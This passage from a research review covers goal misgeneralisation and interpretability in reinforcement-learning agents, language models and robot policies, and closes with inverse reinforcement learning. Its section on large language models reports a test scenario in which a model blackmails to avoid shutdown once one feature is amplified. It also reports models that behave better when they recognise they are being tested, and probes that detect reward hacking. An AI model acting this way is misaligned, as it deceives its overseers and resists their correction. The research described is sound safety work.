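The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. The actor therefore behaved as if its goal were to move right, while the critic's estimates fitted the goal of being at the wall. Training had never penalised either of them for this, because an agent that moved right always touched the coin, which ended the level.

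Attribution maps for the same critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They also highlighted some enemies and saws, and it was often unclear why a contribution was positive or negative. From the maps alone, Koch and colleagues could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, not that the agent would walk through the coin.

### The wrong paddle

Importance maps also looked reassuring in Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents could learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game makes that paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their vertical positions are over 99% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable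 cue.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered this with an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of objects and their properties, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one situation, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To test whether ordinary deep agents used the same shortcut, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent then did no better than random play. The maps for the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy but did not show how the agents used each object.

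The researchers easily corrected the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. It then learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but it is a less clear case of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun, because the agents did not competently pursue something else when the opponent was invisible. They may have been trying to return the ball all along, using the opponent's paddle to locate it. If so, a feature that tracks the paddle helps the agent locate the ball and is not part of its goal.

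The same researchers' agents had a different problem in the game Kangaroo. The player's task is to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so the agents stayed there and did that. They were pursuing the training reward, which poorly matched the intended task.

### Corners, colours and keys

Koch and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation in mazes. One agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. Another agent learned to reach a yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape.

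In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it was already carrying.

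The agent had learned to pursue more keys than it could use. A feature that responded to keys could not have shown this during training, because an agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have needed the same feature. The two agents behave differently only when there are more keys than they need to open the chests.

### Eleven channels for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these maze agents in detail. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

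They first tried to predict which it would do. In most mazes there is a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. After discarding mazes without one, and mazes with the cheese in the training region, they had 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

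- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has more than one goal and that the maze influences which one it pursues. They also suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, since straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. The evidence for this is weaker, because leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of twelve similar networks this distance had no effect or the opposite effect.

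Next they looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. By eye, they picked out 11 channels with positive activations at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the agent when it isn't. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

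Setting a single activation in one of the channels to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This is far better evidence that a feature guides behaviour than the attributions in CoinRun are, because the intervention changed what the agent did.

The channels probably encode the position of the cheese rather than a decision to go there. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a strong activation is not enough to make it go somewhere. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector" for a maze by subtracting the network's activations without the cheese from its activations with it. When they subtracted this vector as the agent ran, the agent was much less likely to head for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were not there. The vector also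 worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. These results fit object coding, but they would also fit an affordance code for something the agent can collect, because the mazes contained no other object to collect.

### What the channels do not explain

The 11 channels are only part of the mechanism. Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the agent to a chosen square by taking the probabilities of the *t* correct moves along the direct route and calculating their geometric mean:

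P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of each move along the route to the chosen square was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These figures are not success rates. At 0.695 per move, the chance of completing a ten-step route without deviating is under 3%, though an agent can deviate and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese.

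The channels also seem to carry more than the position of the cheese, because otherwise the 11% figure would have been zero. In a broader test, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 1.26% when its position was random. One would expect a larger difference if the channels carried only the position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%.

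Each vector also steered the agent in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, but adding the vector did not strengthen it. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Mini and colleagues identified channels for the cheese but not for the corner goal.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to examine a maze agent from the same experiments. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese, but the agent moved in the opposite direction, towards the top right corner. One possible explanation was that the agent treated the corner as a first stop on its way to the cheese. To test this, they placed the agent in the corner,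 where it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. They looked at only a few mazes, but the test provides evidence against this explanation that the saliency map alone could not.

### Several goals in turn

The Heist agent described earlier instead uses the same channels for all its targets. It collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, then a gem. When the experimenters put these four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem. It still took the blue key first 93% of the time, as it had needed to in training.

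The experimenters could change this preference by adding the same number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. To find out why, they tracked the activations through whole episodes. In one channel, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to nearly zero, and the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over the episode. Adding a number therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, as if the agent already had the blue key. It is unclear why subtracting one leads to the red key.

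The experimenters call this mechanism spatial gating. They tested it by setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, which made the agent go to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, so the effect depended on the place, not the object there. This counts against the alternative explanation that negative values suppress targets until the agent is due to pursue them, because setting those values to zero should then have attracted the agent.

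Searching for the channels most active at the target, which worked for the cheese, would have missed this mechanism. Probes did not reveal it either, although they identified the current target from a middle layer with 99.3% accuracy. The negative regions might mark places with something to collect (affordance coding) or places the agent will visit later (policy coding). In Heist these are the same places, because the agent normally has to collect everything. The results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and the added numbers may push it into states that never occur in normal play. Setting activations to zero is a more natural test, since zero is within their usual range.

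### How goals form during training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history, without looking inside its network. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Most agents were trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with new colours or shapes, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

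The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents usually gave shape more weight than colour, although the one that chose the yellow star over the red gem favoured colour. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features from the first, even when the second goal lacked them.

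To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an object's value as φ·Sw. Here φ lists the object's features as zeros and ones, *w* is a list of ten numbers that training changes, and S is a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others. Each stage of training raises the value of its goal towards a fixed level, 1/τ. If *w*₀ is the list before the stage and φ_g describes the goal, the list afterwards is approximately

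w = w₀ + ((1/τ − φ_g·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²) Sᵀφ_g.

For example, suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the fixed level is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 each to "black" and "cross".

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
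| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, "red" keeps its value, and "black" gains less than it would have without the earlier training. A red cross is worth 5 and a black cross 4, so this agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though its last training goal was the black one.

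The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, all with PPO and the same type of network. The ten numbers in *w* summarise behaviour and do not correspond to any features found in the networks. Researchers can therefore use the model to choose which goals to test for, but not to learn how an agent represents them.

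### Why the maze reading was better

In CoinRun, the first reading relied on a feature's contribution to the value estimate, in levels where the coin and the end wall always appeared together. Mini and colleagues instead used mazes in which the cheese and the corner called for different moves, and measured how editing the features changed the agent's actions. They needed both the new mazes and the edits. If the cheese had stayed in the corner, the agent would probably have gone there with or without the cheese channels, so editing those channels would have shown little. Without the edits, the new mazes would have shown that the agent often went to the cheese, but not which features guided it there.

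Hilton and colleagues intervened on the features for saws and enemies, but not on the one for coins. Deleting the coin feature in ordinary levels would not have shown whether the agent pursues coins, because an agent that keeps running right hits the coin anyway. A better test would be to put the coin on a side ledge, edit the coin feature, and see whether the agent turns towards the ledge or away from it. An agent that ignores the coin wherever it lies, as their agent mostly did, should not react to the edit.

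Researchers can also automate the search for situations that separate an agent's possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore, without rewards, 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. Their proprietary algorithm compared the images with those from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent trained on the average of the two rewards, it got the coin in 65.42%.

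All these tests depend on a list of possible goals, and the right one may not be on it. Mini and colleagues compared the cheese with the corner because they knew where the cheese had been in training, but in some mazes the agent went to neither.

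## Does a goal that can be decoded control what the agent does?

Editing the maze agent's cheese channels often sent it to another part of the maze, so those channels helped to control its behaviour. Researchers have also decoded goals, or information about them, from a language model and from robot policies, but there is much less evidence that this information controls what those systems do. An agent's goal often appears in its input, as a symbol on a map or a word in an instruction. A network can carry this information through many layers without it affecting what the agent does, and a probe will still find it.

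### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and co-workers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of text symbols. The model was shown the whole grid, including the walls, the goal and its own position. It reasoned briefly in writing, then output one move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floor to mazes. The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

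The experimenters wanted to know what map of the grid the model holds just before it starts to reason, so they recorded its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, which are fixed markers that follow every grid. They trained a probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. The probe's predictions for all the cells form a decoded map.

A non-linear probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as goals. Its top prediction for the goal's position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much less accurate at identifying walls.

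Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But a linear probe of this kind is poorly suited to the task however the model stores the map. For the cell at (x, y), its score for the label "goal" is

score = w·h + ux + vy + b,

where *h* is the list of activations and *w*, *u*, *v* and *b* are learned. The term w·h is the same for every cell, so different activations raise or lower all the scores together and never change which cell scores highest. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

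The experimenters then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

However, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid when it was 7 by 7, and 61.1% when it was 15 by 15. The model therefore had better information than the decoded map contains. Some moves that were wrong on the true grid may also fit the decoded map by luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good on open floor.

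Reasoning moved the activations towards what this report calls policy coding. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The activations contained only a little information about longer plans. Even before the reasoning, the best probe predicted the next five moves correctly just 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

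### Swapping the activations

To test whether the model uses the decoded information, the experimenters made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. They ran the model on one grid while copying in activations from the other. They tried this at three layers, on the marker tokens used for probing and on the grid tokens. In 456 runs, patching a single layer never changed the move.

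Patching all the layers at once did change the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. This reveals little about how the model represents its goal, because patching the grid tokens in every layer is much like giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the action probably supplies the new move directly.

The failure at the marker tokens is more interesting because the probe could locate the goal there. The model can still attend to the grid while it reasons, so it may not need the summary that the probe reads, though the experiment doesn't rule out that it uses it. The experimenters suggest that the information is spread over many layers, in which case the unpatched layers could make up for the patched one.

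### A key without a door

The same model solved every grid in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. The experimenters then removed the door and left the key. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, one of two equally short routes to the goal passed over a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

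Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it learned an affordance, that keys open things, and is still drawn to a key when there is nothing to open. Similarly, after training in which every key was useful, Koch and colleagues' agent collected more keys than it had chests to open.

The instructions could also explain the model's attraction to keys, because the prompt still included the rule that keys unlock doors, with emphasis on picking up the key first. An experimenter could test this by calling the key a pebble but keeping the rule that it unlocks doors. If the model still went to the pebble, the rule would be enough to explain the attraction; otherwise, the attraction would have come from what the model learned about keys in training. The probes covered only grids without keys, so they don't show whether the model represents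 a key in the same way as a goal.

### Robots that fetch the usual object

A robot's goal should be easier to decode than a maze agent's, because the user states it in the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the instruction also controls what the robot does. They studied two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video frames as well as actions.

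Each simulated scene contained six objects, including the target in the original instruction. Without changing the scene, the experimenters asked for a different object that was also visible and within reach. They did the same in six real scenes. The table shows how often each policy made a committed approach to either object.

| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
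| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies usually went on to complete the original task, so they were competent at something the user had not asked for. They may have been moving to remembered coordinates rather than seeking the original object, since either behavior would bring them to it.

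The policies did use language to some extent. When the experimenters replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original tasks in these scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. In LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene and a policy needs the instruction to tell which one to do, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, and none of the other three policies did better than 12.0%. This suggests that the policies learn to follow instructions when they need them to succeed in training, and otherwise rely on the scene.

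Linear probes on the instruction tokens identified the requested object almost perfectly in both VLAs. But the instruction names the object, so a probe on the raw text would also have succeeded. The result shows only that the networks retained the name, not that they had formed a goal of fetching the object.

### What fine-tuning changed

The probes were almost perfect both before and after the VLAs were fine-tuned on the robot tasks, but fine-tuning changed how prominent the requested object was in the activations. Jiang and colleagues ran the policies on every combination of scene and requested object, then divided the activations at the instruction tokens into 12 components. For each component, they calculated how much variance the scene explained that the object didn't, and vice versa. This is the same subtraction that researchers used to separate affordances from objects in brain scans.

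Fine-tuning raised the scene's unique share and lowered the object's in all 12 components, at every layer the experimenters analysed from the second onward. Plots of π0.5's activations showed a similar change. The activations grouped by requested object before fine-tuning, but those in the middle layers grouped by scene afterwards.

A linear probe can miss such a change because it needs only one direction that separates the objects, even if that direction accounts for a very small part of the activations. Later layers may respond mainly to the larger differences between scenes, which would explain how a policy could encode the request clearly and still fetch something else.

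Other measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. The instruction tokens made up 25.6% to 27.9% of the measured input to π0.5's actions in LIBERO, and only 9.7% on the real robot. In one example, attention from the requested object's name stayed on the tomato sauce after the request changed to barbecue sauce. Jiang and colleagues make no causal claim. An experimenter could test one by amplifying the requested object's direction in a fine-tuned policy and seeing whether the arm changes course.

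### Goals in the weights

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent trained with PPO on Craftax, a survival game based on Crafter. The agent earns reward from a long list of achievements that require fighting, gathering and crafting. It is a transformer with about five million weights and a memory of recent observations.

The experimenters listed goals the agent might have, including intermediate steps towards later achievements, and trained a linear probe for each. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes on the raw observation, since what the agent sees and carries often makes its next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

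The experimenters conclude that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe scores are weak evidence for this, because the baseline was already accurate and left little room for improvement. The failed steering is stronger evidence, though it tested only the directions the probes had found. A more sensitive test would use moments when the agent sees the same thing but then acts differently. The raw observation could not predict which action follows, so a successful probe would have to use information the agent had stored.

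They had more success with the agent's weights, using the following method:

1. They trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. A penalty on changes to the weights kept the copy close to the original.
2. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed, and transferred only the most changed ones to the original agent.
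3. They measured how much of the new reward the original agent now earned.

Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained copy's five million weights to the original agent was enough to make it do as well as the copy. With 1% of the weights transferred, agents crafted torches, built bridges across water or hunted cows, depending on the reward used to retrain the copy.

The experiment shows only that changing these weights is enough to give the agent new goals, not that the weights contain the goals it already had. Fine-tuning could have created a preference that the agent did not have before. The number of weights is also small partly because the method's penalty discouraged widespread changes.

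The experimenters suspect that fine-tuning strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow, and did not redirect any long-term planning. They also found no common set of weights that they could change to give the agent an arbitrary goal. The method is therefore better for changing an agent's behaviour than for finding out what goal it was already pursuing.

### Reading in one layer and steering in another

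A goal may be easy to read at one depth in a network and easier to change at another. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of other agents. Those agents visited coloured places in a certain order, either moving through a grid world or controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading.

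In the grid world, linear probes could nevertheless decode the recorded agent's current subgoal. Their accuracy rose up to the fourth of the network's six layers and stayed high through the last. Their confidence also rose as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. The network had evidently inferred the subgoal from the agent's behaviour rather than copying its name from an instruction.

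The experimenters then tried to choose the subgoal themselves. For each subgoal *g*, they trained a matrix U_g that changes the activations *h* in one layer,

h′ = h + U_g h,

while leaving the network's own weights alone. Switching on these controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the subgoal in the last layer.

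Kobayashi and colleagues explain that a network needs several layers to turn a destination into individual moves. By the last layer, the next move is largely settled, so changing the subgoal there comes too late. A researcher who steers at the layer where a probe decodes the goal best could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the goal.

The controllers are less direct evidence than the edits to the Sokoban agent's plan, which used the probes' own directions. The experimenters trained each controller to produce a chosen behaviour, and it may have done so without changing whatever the probes read. But they also trained a second network that found controllers without subgoal labels, and these again led to individual subgoals. That makes it more likely that the original network was already organised around subgoals.

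### Can one goal take many forms?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They argue that goals are multiply realisable, meaning that two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. Even a single system could have several mechanisms for the same goal, and a probe that has learned to detect one might miss the others.

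To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

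The weights must contain the information in some form, because they determine everything the network does. The difficulty is that different weights can do the same thing. Take a network with two hidden units and the output

a₂(a₁·x) + b₂(b₁·x),

where *x* is the input and the other letters are weights. Swapping the two units rearranges the weights but leaves the output unchanged, as does doubling a₁ and halving a₂. A probe on raw weights would have to learn that all these versions are equivalent.

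The probes and interventions described above mostly avoid this problem because they work on activations within a single network. A direction found in one maze can be tested in another because the same weights process it. Researchers can also choose the inputs, for example by moving the cheese while keeping the maze fixed. Even with Rajcic and Søgaard's networks, running each one on points from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned.

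Their objection is stronger when a researcher applies a probe from one agent to another, because the second agent may represent the same goal differently. The objection also doesn't depend on the experiment. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese but registers only that it is searching for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse would then identify the goal as cheese, so to identify it, the researcher would have to know that the yellow things around the mouse are cheese.

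Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals may be useful in practice, but would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations. The observer then again faces the difficulty of thinking of the situations in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour.

### Large language models

By December 2026, AI companies were using internal features to investigate their own large models, but they had the same trouble telling which features affect behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a language model that respond to the word "green" in similar contexts. When someone asks the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature mainly feeds into later features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer to a question about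 the code for green.

The company found a similar difference among features related to desperation. It tested them in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, normally refuses to blackmail anyone. Strengthening one of the features made it do so, while strengthening the others had no effect. That feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, whereas the others connected to features for discussing it.

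Such connections help only modestly in picking out the right feature. Anthropic gave another of its models ten groups of similar features and had it rank the features by how likely they were to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when given the connections and the words that each feature promotes.

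*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction therefore affected behaviour, but the intervention did not show what goal the model was pursuing.

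Other methods are meant to read more of a model's internal state at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the auditors checked these cases with other methods.

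Some companies use narrower probes as alarms. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that its probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies attempts to earn a reward by cheating. The probes can do this without a full account of the model's goals.

Anthropic has also put less emphasis on complete explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says its interpretability team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

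## How far do an agent's features narrow down its goals?

A goal that can be decoded from an agent's features may not control its behaviour, so finding out what the agent pursues also requires looking at what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how much behaviour can reveal about goals. Features add information only if they rule out goals that are consistent with the behaviour.

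### One inequality per choice

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the inverse problem of finding the reward from an environment and an optimal agent's behaviour in it. The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

For example, in the row-of-cells game, an agent faces a saw with a coin behind it. Jumping returns 0.8, which is 1 for the coin minus a 0.2 penalty for the jump. Walking into the saw ends the episode and returns *x*, the value the agent places on touching a saw. Jumping is best whenever *x* is below 0.8, so an agent would jump whether it hates saws (*x* = −1), is indifferent to them (*x* = 0), or likes them but likes the coin more (*x* = 0.5).

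Ng and Russell's method produces one such inequality for each action the agent passed over in each state. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among the rewards that fit, but it isn't evidence that the chosen one is right.

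### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Some changes to a reward never affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for potential-based shaping, which turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as it is 0 once the episode is over. Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts, so the return changes by −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does.

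Suppose Φ is 0.5 when the next cell holds a coin and 0 otherwise. Stepping onto a gem with a coin behind it now earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and taking the coin earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before. Nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether an agent gets its whole reward from the coin or half of its return for coming close. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change preserves optimal behaviour in every environment.

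More data would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same distribution of observations, so no estimation method can distinguish them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general version, in which behaviour also does not determine the rewards for anything the agent never encounters.

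*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards each kind of evidence can distinguish. It shows that an agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than a perfect one, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much return it loses by making it. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's return minus the best available return. With β at 5, an agent that is indifferent to saws walks into them 1.8% of the time. If touching a saw is worth −1 to it, the rate is about 0.01%. A perfect agent never walks into them in either case. However, the observer has to know that the mistakes follow this formula, and even then can't detect shaping.

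Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because any reward that fits an optimal agent's choices will lead to the same behaviour again, but it matters when the environment changes. If every saw in training kills, the agent's behaviour gives no evidence of how much it values touching a saw and surviving, so a reward inferred from that behaviour could predict anything about how it will treat saws that are switched off. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. Wherever the transition probabilities change, one can choose any expected reward for each action and find a reward function that gives those values and still fits the old behaviour.

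### Rational, or consistently wrong?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent is optimal or knows how it errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner *p* turns the reward R into a policy p(R). The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward.

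One might hope to settle the matter by preferring the simplest pair. The following pairs all fit an agent that jumps over saws, and all are simple to describe once one knows the policy:

- a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the agent does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for doing exactly what the agent does

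Simplicity also can't distinguish a reasonable pair (p, R) from its double negative, which combines the reward −R with a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. The second description is only slightly longer than the first. Under the second description, an agent that always reaches the coin might want to avoid coins but always choose the actions that serve that goal worst. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which observation cannot supply.

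They were concerned with people, whose biases nobody designed. We know more about a trained agent because an algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward. This makes a planner that reliably does the opposite very unlikely, though it doesn't show that the agent pursues the training reward. The network's internals can also rule out some planners. For example, the competing routes inside the Sokoban agent are hard to reconcile with a fixed list of moves. But the internals cannot remove the double negative, because the same weights fit both the claim that later layers maximise a channel called "goodness" and the claim that they minimise the same channel called "badness".

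*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a declared level of suboptimality for each demonstrator to limit the rewards that could explain its behaviour. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it, though the method needs someone to set the levels.

### Changing the environment

A better experiment can often resolve the ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first concerns the units in which an agent counts its reward, which no experiment can reveal but which don't affect behaviour. The second arises only because a particular environment never forces the agent to make a choice that would distinguish between its possible goals.

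For example, their agent takes the shortest path through a maze to a place *x* and stays there. It might be rewarded only at *x*, or it might also get a smaller reward at a place *y* on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent chooses *y* over *x* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, then *y* is rewarding, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare.

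The saw allows a similar test. If we remove the coin behind it and end the episode after one move, jumping returns −0.2. An agent that is indifferent to saws should then walk into one to avoid that loss, while an agent that dislikes saws should still jump.

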